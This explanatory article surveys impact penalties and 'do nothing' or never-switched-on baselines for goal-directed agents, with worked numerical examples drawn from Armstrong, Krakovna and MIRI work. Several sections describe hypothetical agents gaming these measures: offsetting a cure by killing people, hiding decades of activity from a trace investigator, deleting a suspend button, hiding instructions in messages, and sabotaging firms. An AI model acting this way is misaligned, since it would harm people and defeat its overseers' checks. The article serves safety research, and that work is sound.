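# Counterfactual and "do nothing" baselines in goal-directed agents

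## Goals, side effects and the choice of a reference world

A goal-directed agent is a computer system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks one that scores well on a goal its designers wrote down. Counterfactual and "do nothing" baselines are proposals for keeping such an agent from disturbing more of the world than its task requires. Each proposal uses a hypothetical world, such as one in which the agent stood idle or was never switched on. In most proposals, the agent loses more points the more the actual world differs from the hypothetical one. In a few, the agent plans as though the hypothetical world were the actual one.

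A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. *Overreach* is action by the agent beyond what the task needs or permits. The *baseline* is the reference world or state with which designers compare the results of the agent's actions. An *impact penalty* lowers the agent's score by an amount that grows with the difference between those results and the baseline.

### How a modest goal rewards extreme action

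Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI systems safe, often explain the problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring in water after the cauldron overflows. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Mickey does this by writing a program that assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the expected score of each available action and outputs one with a high expected score. The maximum score is 1, so adding water to a full cauldron earns no extra points.

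The trouble comes from maximizing the expected score. The broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so a plan's expected score is the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and another precaution can nearly always raise that probability a little. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might turn out to require water slightly above the brim. In *AI Alignment*, a set of lecture slides, Yudkowsky writes this as an inequality: a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance. Since the score contains no term for effort, water or wet floors, that gain of 0.0009 points is enough to justify any precaution, including a second broom in case the first one breaks. MIRI's transcript of the lecture, also titled *AI Alignment*, gives an extreme example in which an agent with galactic-scale technology pours enormous volumes of water on the cauldron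 for a minute increase in probability.

The second difficulty is that Mickey left things out of the broom's score. His own preferences would include something like −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone dies, and many other entries. If the broom could only choose between a full cauldron and an empty one, the short score and the complete one would rank the same option highest. As the broom gets more options, the two scores start to rank different ones highest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, says that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

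This argument is about what a score favours, not what a particular machine will do. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, grant that an AI without much power will probably pursue its goal in the ways its designers intended. An agent that stops searching at the first adequate plan may also never find an extreme one. The example becomes more compelling as the agent has more options and searches them more thoroughly.

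### Why not list what the agent must leave alone?

Adding penalties for individual side effects to an agent's goal is of limited help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that scores points for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every such disruption. A score that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task.

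The list must also grow as the agent becomes more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that killing a patient and destroying every cell in her body is compatible with the goal "cure this person's cancer", so the designer adds a clause against killing. A more powerful system has more ways of affecting people, so the designer also needs clauses against imprisoning them or reducing their happiness or their sense of liberty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal score into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. Designers usually manage the first part reasonably well, because the task is what they were thinking about. The second part resembles the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI in which describing an action requires specifying what stays the same as well as what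 changes.

A general rule to change little could cover side effects that designers had not imagined or listed. The same rule might also serve many different machines, since knocking over furniture is a bad idea for a painting robot and a cleaning robot alike. Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the hope that restraint may be an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values. They use an example from Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate "and do nothing else", the condition that low-impact research addresses.

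Penalising an agent for changing the world does not fully spare its designer from judging which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that stands idle. If one reaction produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, the penalty favours the first reaction. The designer has to build some judgement about harm into the way change is measured.

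### The general form of an impact penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's total score as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a weight that fixes how much impact matters relative to the task. They want u to have an upper limit, with performance close to that limit not too hard to reach, and R to have none. Otherwise the agent might accept a very large penalty in exchange for a still larger gain on the task.

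Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broom can choose between a modest plan to carry a few buckets and stop, with u = 0.999 and R = 0.01, and an extreme plan that floods the workshop, with u = 0.99999 and R = 5. Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0. Without a penalty, the extreme plan wins by about 0.001. With μ = 1, the modest plan wins, scoring 0.989 against about −4 for the extreme one. With μ = 0.0001, the penalty is too small and the extreme plan wins again. With μ = 200, the penalty for even a few buckets exceeds the value of a full cauldron, so the broom does nothing. A wide range of weights, from roughly 0.0002 to 100, gives the intended behaviour in this example.

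Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a suitable μ will be so easy to find in real cases. A designer could begin with a very large μ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. But nobody knows in advance how wide the useful range is, so after a million steps at which the agent does nothing, the next step might skip the useful range and produce dangerous behaviour. There may also be no useful range, because even a small action has large consequences if people notice that the AI has acted, report it and argue about it. If the modest plan in the example also had a penalty of 5, the extreme plan would beat it at every weight, leaving only a flood or an idle broom. MIRI makes a similar argument from physics. An agent that learns about gravity can infer that every particle it moves affects every other particle that a ray of light could reach from there,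 so a penalty that counts the number of things disturbed penalises all actions equally.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the same structure, with the penalty applied at each time step. They prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because a rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however much anyone wanted one. A penalty of suitable size outweighs the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette.

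The formula leaves three things open:

- **The baseline.** Something has to count as "no impact". The state of the world at the start is the simplest candidate, but Amodei and colleagues object that an agent with this baseline would resist all change, including the natural course of events and the actions of other people.
- **The measure of difference.** Two descriptions of the same room can give different answers. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which is either a constant feature of the environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how one represents it.
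- **The weight.** Besides setting the agent's caution, μ has to convert the units of R into the units of u. Lindner and colleagues add that designers often find it by trial and error, with the risk of overshooting just described.

### States, actions and world models

Most later proposals use a standard model of the agent's situation. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. At each step the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. One available action is the *no-op*, which stands for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. Someone still has to choose the definition, and it is not obvious which action counts as doing nothing for a robot halfway through lifting a heavy box.

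To choose among actions, an agent needs a *world model* to predict what would follow from each. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the core of a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. Because the agent rarely observes the whole state, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds a belief about the hidden parts, which the agent revises as observations arrive.

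An impact penalty requires the world model to predict both what happens under the agent's plan and what happens in the baseline. R is the difference between the two predictions. If the plan goes ahead, the baseline never occurs, so nobody can check the baseline prediction by observation. Naiff and Goel accordingly list the prediction model as a third problem, alongside the default world and the measure of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a related weakness in their scheme, where the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates and might come to modify them.

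### Three ways to suppose that things were different

A baseline rests on a supposition, such as "the agent is off". *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) starts from a familiar account in which supposing a statement means temporarily treating it as true and changing one's other opinions to fit. There are several ways to change them, and they produce different baselines.

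*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of question using the example of sailors whose health may depend on whether they eat fruit, juice or meat. *Conditioning* on fruit means asking how many of the sailors who ate fruit are healthy. If most of them are officers, who also sleep in dry cabins, the answer mixes the effect of the fruit with the effect of the cabins. *Intervening* means asking how many sailors would be healthy if all of them were required to eat fruit. Eating fruit would then no longer depend on rank, so the officers' cabins would not bias the answer. A *counterfactual* question asks whether a particular sailor who ate meat and fell ill would have stayed healthy if he had eaten fruit. The answer has to take account of his illness and anything it reveals about his constitution.

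The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges association, intervention and counterfactuals as rungs of a "ladder of causation". *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that each step up requires stronger assumptions or data, and *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that information from a lower rung cannot settle a question on a higher one. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Maudlin's criticism that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and finds the boundary between the top two rungs questionable on logical grounds too. Wherever that boundary lies, anyone choosing a baseline still has to decide which facts about the actual world carry over into the reference world.

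Suppose an office robot runs every day unless the power fails. Conditional on the robot being off, there has probably been a power cut, so comparing with that world would count every lit lamp in the building as an effect of the robot. An intervention that only holds the robot's switch at "off" leaves the lamps lit. The counterfactual baseline also keeps the day's events, so if a visitor broke a window at noon, the window is broken in the baseline too.

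Armstrong and Levinstein use conditioning. They note in a footnote that subjunctive or counterfactual suppositions may be better for someone interested in what switching the AI on causes, rather than what its being on is evidence for, but they leave these aside for simplicity. That choice matters less in their setup because a chance event decides whether the AI comes on, so the "off" world need not contain a power cut.

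Later authors tend to call any baseline "counterfactual", although different baselines require different kinds of reasoning. Naiff and Goel point out that a comparison with a past in which the agent never acted is counterfactual in the strict sense, because the agent did act. Comparing the agent's next action with a no-op requires only causal reasoning, because it concerns the future. This is one attraction of the stepwise baselines in later work. Philosophers similarly distinguish indicative suppositions ("if the agent is off") from subjunctive ones ("if the agent were off"), and Gebharter (2026) proposes a causal account that covers both.

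### Comparing with another world, or planning as if in it

In the first family of proposals, the agent's beliefs about its own situation stay accurate. Its world model shows the workshop with the broom switched on and the water rising. The reference world appears only in R, as the baseline the agent should not stray too far from.

The second family changes the starting point of the agent's planning. MIRI describes an agent with a suspend button and a score adjusted so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses it. The agent therefore behaves as if a press had zero probability. As intended, it has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working and would approve an update that deleted the button's code as useless. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the idea to a pair of AIs, each of which plans as if the other were off, although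 both are on.

An impact penalty depends on the measure R tracking the changes that people care about. An agent that plans from a false supposition can do without such a measure, as in the button example, but it neglects whatever matters only in the actual world. It may also find evidence against the supposition. For example, if Armstrong and Levinstein's two AIs are robots that can see each other moving, their behaviour is likely to become undefined.

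## Comparison with a world in which the agent was never switched on

Between 2012 and 2015, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford developed an impact penalty based on the *never-switched-on baseline*, the world as it would probably be if nobody had ever activated the agent. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) begins with a superintelligent AI that has no such penalty. If that AI is going to fill the universe with paper clips, knowing its goal matters more for predicting the future than knowing anything else, including who the next US president will be. If an AI has little impact, however, learning whether it exists should change our predictions little.

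### A signal that almost always gets through

In the 2012 version, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI that will act in the world. The code travels along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. Armstrong and Levinstein instead use one AI and a start signal that passes through an unstable gas. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The penalty R measures how much the AI's prediction given X differs from its prediction given ¬X.

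The signal must have some chance of failing, because the probability of an event A given ¬X is

P(A | ¬X) = P(A and ¬X) / P(¬X)

and if the signal could never fail, this would be zero divided by zero. The chance of failure can be as small as the designers like. If the signal fails once in a million times and rain falls on half of those occasions, the probability of rain given ¬X is one half, and it would still be one half if the signal failed once in a billion times. Since the designers built the AI to use it, they will want X to be almost certain.

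Using a physical event also makes the counterfactual specific. An AI might never have existed for many reasons, such as its programmers losing interest, and each leads to a different world, but a blocked signal changes one small thing at a known moment. The AI still has to find X in its world model, though, and when a commenter suggested that it might identify the wrong event, Armstrong agreed that the whole method would then fail.

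A very small chance of failure also has a drawback, which Armstrong (2015) discusses in *Humans get different counterfactuals*. If the AI failed to start, people might conclude that something nearly impossible had happened, decide that all their models were wrong, and behave erratically. Or they might switch the AI on again. Either way, the world given ¬X would be a poor approximation of a world without the AI.

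His remedy is to send the signal through an earlier stage, Y, that blocks it 1% of the time, and to make sure that people cannot tell which stage failed. If the chance of a block at X is one in a million, people who find the AI off will be about 99.99% confident that Y blocked the signal. A one-in-a-hundred failure is common enough for them to have planned for it, perhaps by committing themselves not to try again at once. The AI's baseline is still ¬X, but the people in that baseline behave as they would after an ordinary failure.

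If the press filmed the launch, the worlds with the AI on and off would differ from the first minute, whatever the AI did next. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore hide the AI in a sealed box. The box keeps people from seeing whether the AI is running, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions rather than its mere existence. The penalty, not the box, is meant to restrain the AI. In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong gives the AI a private room and enough tools to do whatever it wants. After an hour, the designers overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously. An AI that has done nothing drastic can then leave no sign that it was ever on.

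### The largest gap in probability

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. Every completely described world therefore has a probability of zero either given X or given ¬X, and comparing worlds one by one shows only that the AI is on in some of them and off in others. *Coarse-graining* avoids this by grouping together all worlds that agree on a chosen list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one combination of values, their penalty is

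R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination.

The table applies the formula to a world with two variables, using invented numbers. Air pressure in Dhaka is either high or low, and the Shanghai stock exchange closes either up or down.

| Pressure | Exchange | Given ¬X | Given X: modest plan | Given X: market takeover | Given X: market tied to weather |
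|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| High | Down | 0.20 | 0.197 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Low | Up | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Low | Down | 0.20 | 0.197 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Largest gap (R)** | | | **0.003** | **0.19** | **0.20** |

Under the modest plan, the AI barely affects the market, and no combination's probability changes by more than 0.003. If the AI takes over the market to fund itself, the exchange almost always closes up and R rises to 0.19. The formula uses combinations because checking each variable separately would miss cases like the one in the last column. There, the AI has made the market follow the weather and R is 0.20, even though the exchange still closes up 60% of the time and pressure is still high half the time.

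Two variables would leave a powerful AI plenty of room for unwanted changes. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of them, as varied as possible, so that the AI cannot gain much power without disturbing some. In 2012 Armstrong's list included the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI estimates them, and their definitions need not be perfect. The closing numbers of the exchange could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange does not exist and the wire carries noise. The designers must leave out variables that depend directly on X. The AI's own electricity use would reveal whether it was switched on, but the electricity use of the whole county may be acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

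Taken literally, the maximum works badly with so many variables. Suppose there are 40 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low, and the AI forces one of them to be high. There are about a trillion combinations, and the probability of each changes by about one trillionth, so R is almost zero even though one variable's chance of being high has risen from 50% to 100%. The sizes of these changes add up to 1, however many variables there are. Armstrong considered a sum of this kind in 2012, and the later paper allows for "softer" versions of the maximum.

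The choice of variables also matters. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument that tracking large objects, such as mountains and planets, does not avoid the need to choose. An AI might calculate that its work has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that in a billion years the planets will be far from where they would have been. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. Even a long and varied list of variables does not rule out evasion. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every variable to its expected value, and they intend the penalty to stop the AI before it gets that far.

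### The difference to many utility functions

Armstrong and Levinstein's next measure replaces physical variables with utility functions, which assign a score to each possible future. If the AI has little impact, then learning that X happened should hardly change the expected score of any of them. The penalty is

R = max over u′ and f of |E(u′ | f, X) − E(u′ | f, ¬X)|

where E is the expected value, u′ is any utility function from a large set, and f is any selection of facts that could be true whether or not the AI came on.

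Conditioning on the facts f prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. Suppose the AI secretly bets a country's savings on a fair coin. The country's expected wealth is the same given X and given ¬X, so without f the penalty is zero. But switching on the AI makes the country much richer given that the coin will land heads, and much poorer given tails, so R is large in both cases.

Somebody still has to choose the utility functions, because including every possible one does not work. Armstrong explains why in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), using the example of an AI with four outputs. Three turn on coloured lights, and the fourth starts a nuclear war. One possible utility function gives an enormous negative score to a yellow light in a particular room during a particular hour. Under that function, starting the war is a low-impact action compared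 with turning on the yellow light.

One commenter answered that an AI with a sensible picture of the world would probably not treat such a function as reasonable. Armstrong agreed that it was unreasonable, and said this was why designers have to specify what "reasonable" means. His criticism also applies to his own earlier measures. People want an AI to spare the vases in a room and ignore the air currents, but nothing in physics marks the vases as more important. Victoria Krakovna, who developed the relative reachability penalty, said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value.

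This weakens but does not remove the hope of restraining an agent without relying on human values. Armstrong still considers the choice strictly easier than writing down a complete set of values, because people who disagree about politics and morality mostly agree on what a low-impact machine should leave alone. The 2015 paper suggests having the AI, or another superintelligence, select a set of functions likely to contain everything humans care about. That would leave a value-laden choice to the kind of machine the penalty is meant to control.

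### Looking for traces in a slice of the future

Someone who lived in 19th-century London and left no surviving record probably had very little impact. Armstrong's third measure applies this idea to the AI. Fifty years after the start signal, a hypothetical investigator receives the approximate position and velocity of every particle in a slice of time one metre thick, and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. Nothing can get from today to sixty years from now without passing through that slice.

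The investigator is an idealised version of the AI's own reasoning, P, with almost unlimited time and memory. The actual AI has a limited version, P′. It cannot run P, but it can estimate what P would conclude, much as a person can predict that an expert would solve a puzzle without knowing the solution. If S is the data in the slice and B is what the AI knew about the world beforehand, the evidence that the AI was on is the ratio

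P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

A ratio near 1 means that the slice contains almost no evidence either way. The AI chooses the action with the highest value of

E′(u) − λ × E′(ratio)

where E′ is its own expectation for that action, u is the task score between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) is a weight with the same role as μ.

Suppose the only clue in the slice is a scorch mark, which has a 90% chance of being there if the AI was switched on (X) and a 10% chance if it was not (¬X). The ratio of the probability of what is observed given X to its probability given ¬X is 9 when the mark is present and about 0.11 when it is absent. An AI that knows it is on expects an average ratio of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 8.1. If the AI is careful and the chances of a mark are 51% and 50%, the average is about 1.0004. The average cannot fall below 1, so as long as its estimates are consistent, the AI cannot expect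 to gain by planting evidence that it never existed.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a simple difference, |P(g | X, B) − P(g | ¬X, B)|, averaged over likely events g in the slice. They worry that an unlimited investigator with all the data might always detect the AI, however little it did. In another version, they therefore give the investigator a growing random sample of the data and measure the fraction needed before one hypothesis, X or ¬X, is expected to be more than ten times as probable as the other. A tiny sample is enough to detect an AI that has reorganised the world, because it leaves traces everywhere, while a harmless AI might escape notice until the investigator has nearly all the data. As printed, their R is this fraction, so it rises as the AI becomes harder to detect. To serve as a penalty, R would have to be reversed, for example by using one minus the fraction.

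In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) begins to adapt the test to something people could build, using two computers in similarly shielded rooms. He developed the idea with Yudkowsky.

### Forty-nine years of freedom

A reader of *Reduced impact AI* pointed out that the penalty depends only on the slice. A sufficiently advanced AI could do whatever it wanted for 49 years, then spend the last year restoring the world to how it would have been if the AI had never been switched on.

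Armstrong replied that the AI would have to deceive an investigator more intelligent than itself. It would need to recreate all the art and engineering of the missing 49 years, along with whole societies of people with false memories. Light carrying the true history would already have left the Earth, and the AI could not overtake it. If it surrounded the solar system with mirrors to catch the light, it would have to hide the mirrors and account for their material. Armstrong also proposed making the data more precise further from Earth, so that escaping light would be easier to read.

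The reader suggested a second slice at sixty years, to catch any bias the AI had built into the first. Armstrong liked this and proposed using the whole period between the two slices. The reader conceded that hiding the history of that whole period would be very difficult, but thought the AI would have an incentive to make it easier. If people had asked it to help destroy a comet, it might let the comet break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe for 49 years. Armstrong said he would have to think about that more.

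His answer makes a worldwide restoration look implausible, but it does not cover harm that leaves no traces. The same reader noted that the AI could simulate people without restriction. If they could suffer, and the designers then wiped the computer as planned, the slice would contain nothing to penalise. An earlier slice would leave less time for such harm, but Armstrong chose fifty years so that traces of ordinary activity in the room would have time to disappear. With less time, even a harmless AI might be easy to detect unless the designers destroyed the room's contents more thoroughly.

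### Chaos and the voter's breakfast

Small differences grow, so even whether the start signal gets through eventually affects the weather. Naiff and Goel suggest that lifting a finger could alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. A penalty that counted every such consequence would again fail to distinguish between actions.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins as a result. They do not want to call the breakfast high-impact, because many other small events could have changed the result too. They therefore count only the effects that the AI could have predicted. Before breakfast, Alice's chance of winning was about one half whether or not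 the AI was on, so the penalty for the election is close to zero. If the AI had chosen apricots because it knew they would win Alice the vote, her chance with the AI on would have been well above one half, and the penalty would have been large.

The measured difference between the two worlds depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the AI expects its activation to change where the next hurricane strikes, and there are 100 equally likely places. Each place has a 1% chance of being hit whether or not the AI is switched on, so subtracting one probability from the other gives zero everywhere. If the AI instead compares two complete histories, one from each world, the hurricane strikes different places in about 99 cases out of 100. Armstrong specifies in the 2012 post that the AI must estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract.

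In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own accidental effects and force the world back towards the baseline. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that accidental effects do not appear in the AI's probabilities. He suggested treating a hurricane as the combined result of a million small events, any one of which could tip the outcome either way. With even a thousand such events, an AI that was 99% sure how each would turn out would still put the chance of a hurricane within a billionth of one half, so it would have no predicted effect to cancel.

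Yudkowsky answered with a case in which the AI does foresee the result. Someone asks it a mathematical question, the answer "yes" makes them sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel this effect, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can. Another commenter gave a more realistic example, in which the answer might amount to a proof that leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI could predict that its answer would matter a great deal, and that refusing to answer would reveal how important the question was. Christiano's defence works for the sneeze, which no realistic AI could trace to a hurricane, but not for the proof. A useful answer often has large, foreseeable consequences, and the penalty then gives the AI a reason to undo them, just as an AI that had cured cancer might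 kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

Counting only foreseeable effects also raises a moral worry, because it might excuse an AI that releases poison without being able to tell who will die. Suppose a leak will kill ten people at random in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only one in a hundred thousand, so a penalty based on variables that track residents individually would barely detect the leak. The penalty can detect it if the variables also include the city's daily number of deaths, which the leak would raise from about 20 to about 30. The designers therefore have to include the right totals for the penalty to cover harms whose victims the AI cannot identify.

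Including totals does not help if the AI fails to foresee the deaths. R uses the AI's own predictions, so a poor predictor receives a low penalty for harm that a better one would have anticipated. Armstrong and Levinstein count limited foresight as an advantage, though, because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. A better predictor might know exactly what the voter will do after apricots and after biscuits, which would make an ordinary breakfast a high-impact act.

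### Why there may be no safe weight

Even a good measure of difference needs a suitable weight, and the two-variable world above shows how the range of useful weights can vanish. Suppose the modest plan has a task score of 0.9 and the market takeover has a score of 1. With the values of R in the table, the AI chooses the modest plan at any μ between about 0.53 and 300.

Now suppose people notice what the AI has done and the news moves the market, so the modest plan has an R of 0.18 instead of 0.003. The takeover still has an R of 0.19. The modest plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below 5, and it beats the takeover only when μ is above 10, so no weight makes it the best choice. The AI does nothing at μ = 5.3 and takes over the market at μ = 5.2. The modest plan has a lower penalty than the takeover, but at any weight low enough for the AI to act, the difference is too small to make up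 for the plan's lower task score.

Lowering μ in smaller steps does not help here, because the agent goes straight from doing nothing to taking over. Naiff and Goel add that designers might not recognise the safe range even if they reached it, because the AI may foresee long-term effects of its plan that the designers do not.

The example also shows why secrecy matters so much to this baseline. An AI that adds a few paper clips to a stream already passing through its room might go unnoticed and keep its penalty low. An AI that gives the coordinates for destroying a comet cannot keep its penalty low this way, because a world that survives is very different from the world given ¬X. Armstrong therefore exempted the AI's answer from the penalty.

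## Comparison with a world in which the goal was met by other means

An AI that cures cancer makes the world very different from one in which nobody switched it on. Fewer people die, hospitals earn less and the population grows. A penalty based on the never-switched-on baseline counts these changes against the AI, although any cure would cause them. To avoid the penalty, the AI might then kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

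*Offsetting* means counteracting one's own effects to bring the world back towards the baseline. Even a simple agent can do this. Krakovna and colleagues describe a vase on a conveyor belt that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline. The agent can therefore do best by collecting its reward, then putting the vase back and letting it break.

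The *goal-met baseline* is a world in which the goal was met without the agent. If the agent's goal is to cure cancer, the baseline could be a world in which human researchers cured it. Fewer people would die in that world too, so the agent would gain nothing by pushing the death rate back up.

### The cancer example in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people die in some period without a cure and 80 die with one. The penalty is the difference in deaths from the baseline plus the difference in other disruption, on a scale where an undisturbed world is 0.

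| Plan | Deaths | Disruption | Penalty against a world without the AI | Penalty against a world where the cure came otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cure alone | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Cure and 20 concealed killings | 100 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Cure by self-replicating machinery | 80 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

When the baseline is a world without the AI, the killings reduce the penalty from 20 to 2. If every plan with a cure has a task score of 1 and doing nothing has a score of 0, no penalty weight μ makes the cure alone the best plan. The AI cures and kills when μ is below 0.5 and does nothing when μ is above 0.5. When the baseline is a world where the cure came by other means, the cure alone has no penalty, so it is the best plan at any positive μ. The machinery still has a penalty of 50 because its disruption is not part of an ordinary cure.

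The designers do not have to list the consequences of a cure. Lower hospital income and a larger population follow from a cure no matter who discovers it, so they are already in the reference world. Armstrong and Levinstein use this approach because people often have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want from an AI than of the harm it might do.

Some offsetting is useful. For example, a robot that opens the front door on its way to the store should then close it. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) argues that offsetting is desirable when the effect is not part of the objective and undesirable when it is. Naiff and Goel also want some short-term offsetting, but warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. A goal-met baseline can separate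 effects that are part of the objective from those that are not. If the groceries had arrived by other means, the front door would be closed and the fridge would be full, so closing the door brings the robot's world closer to the baseline, while returning the groceries moves it further away.

### Conditioning on the agent's message

The reference world needs some other source of success. Armstrong first supplied one for the AI that gives the coordinates for destroying a comet. In *Reduced impact AI*, if the start signal fails (¬X), the AI's output wire connects to a noisy gas instead, and random fluctuations in the gas produce a message, O. The gas will almost never produce anything useful, but it could produce the right coordinates, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if it did.

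In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the penalty becomes

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

where V is, as before, one combination of values of the chosen variables. Suppose the Earth has a 99% chance of survival with the right coordinates and no chance without them. The original penalty would count the rescue as a change of 0.99 in the probability of survival. With O on both sides, the chance of survival is 99% whether the coordinates came from the AI or from the gas, so the rescue adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI also left its room and started building factories on the Moon, the coordinates would not explain the factories, and the penalty would count them.

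The news that an AI has saved the world also has much the same effect in both worlds, because people in the reference world wrongly conclude that the AI worked.

Daniel Dewey found a flaw in the first formula. If a sensible message appears after the start signal fails, it is more likely that something else, such as a cosmic ray, switched the AI on than that the gas typed the message by luck. The reference world would then contain an active AI, and the penalty would allow whatever that AI did. Armstrong's corrected formula specifies that the gas, and no other process, produced the message.

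A reader of the post doubted that this correction is enough, because something might have controlled the gas. Random noise would produce a particular message of 100 bytes about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts. It is much more likely that aliens arranged the gas as a prank, or that the AI is living in a simulation. An AI that thinks only its immediate surroundings are real may see no reason to spare the rest of the world. The reader suggested keeping messages very short, for example by replacing a question with an n-bit answer with n questions with one-bit answers. Another reader warned that if a different AI answered each part, the AIs could coordinate their answers to have the same effect as one long message.

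The formula does not restrict the content of the message, because O is on both sides and the penalty therefore exempts everything that follows from it. One reader imagined coordinates that would only shrink the comet and redirect it at a city. The AI could also hide instructions in a longer message, and any damage done by people who followed them would be exempt too. Armstrong writes that he has mainly built an AI with no "back channels", meaning that it can affect the world only through its message. The designers have to make the message safe in some other way, such as by accepting only coordinates. One reader proposed asking only for unique answers to mathematical problems that people can check, which would leave less room for a hidden message. Armstrong also considered reducing the penalty for effects that pass through the message instead of removing it.

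### Conditioning on an announced success

Armstrong and Levinstein also try to address the content of the message. They replace the gas with a source that could plausibly write something sensible, such as a person, a chatbot or a less intelligent AI, so that a coherent message is no longer strong evidence that the AI is on. But if the penalty contains no condition, the AI keeps it low by imitating the chatbot perfectly, which makes the AI no more useful than the chatbot. They therefore condition the penalty on a result of the message instead of its words.

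Their example is an AI that gives stock market advice. Its owners decide that if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce that the AI's advice was good (announcement A). The penalty now compares the world given X and A with the world given ¬X and A.

In a more precise version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random device picks one. A is the announcement that the chosen stock outperformed all the others, so

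P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000

If the AI picks the best stock 90% of the time, the penalty without the condition would include the rise in the probability of success from 0.1% to 90%. The condition removes this by comparing only years in which the owners held the best stock. The random device needs luck to pick that stock, but the resulting world is not strange, because some stock does best every year.

The AI could also guarantee its prediction by sabotaging the other 999 companies. If the market has a 2% chance of crashing in an ordinary year, a lucky guess by the random device leaves that chance at 2%. If sabotage raises it to 95%, the penalty is at least 0.93. The AI is therefore penalized for creating a winning stock through sabotage, though not for finding one.

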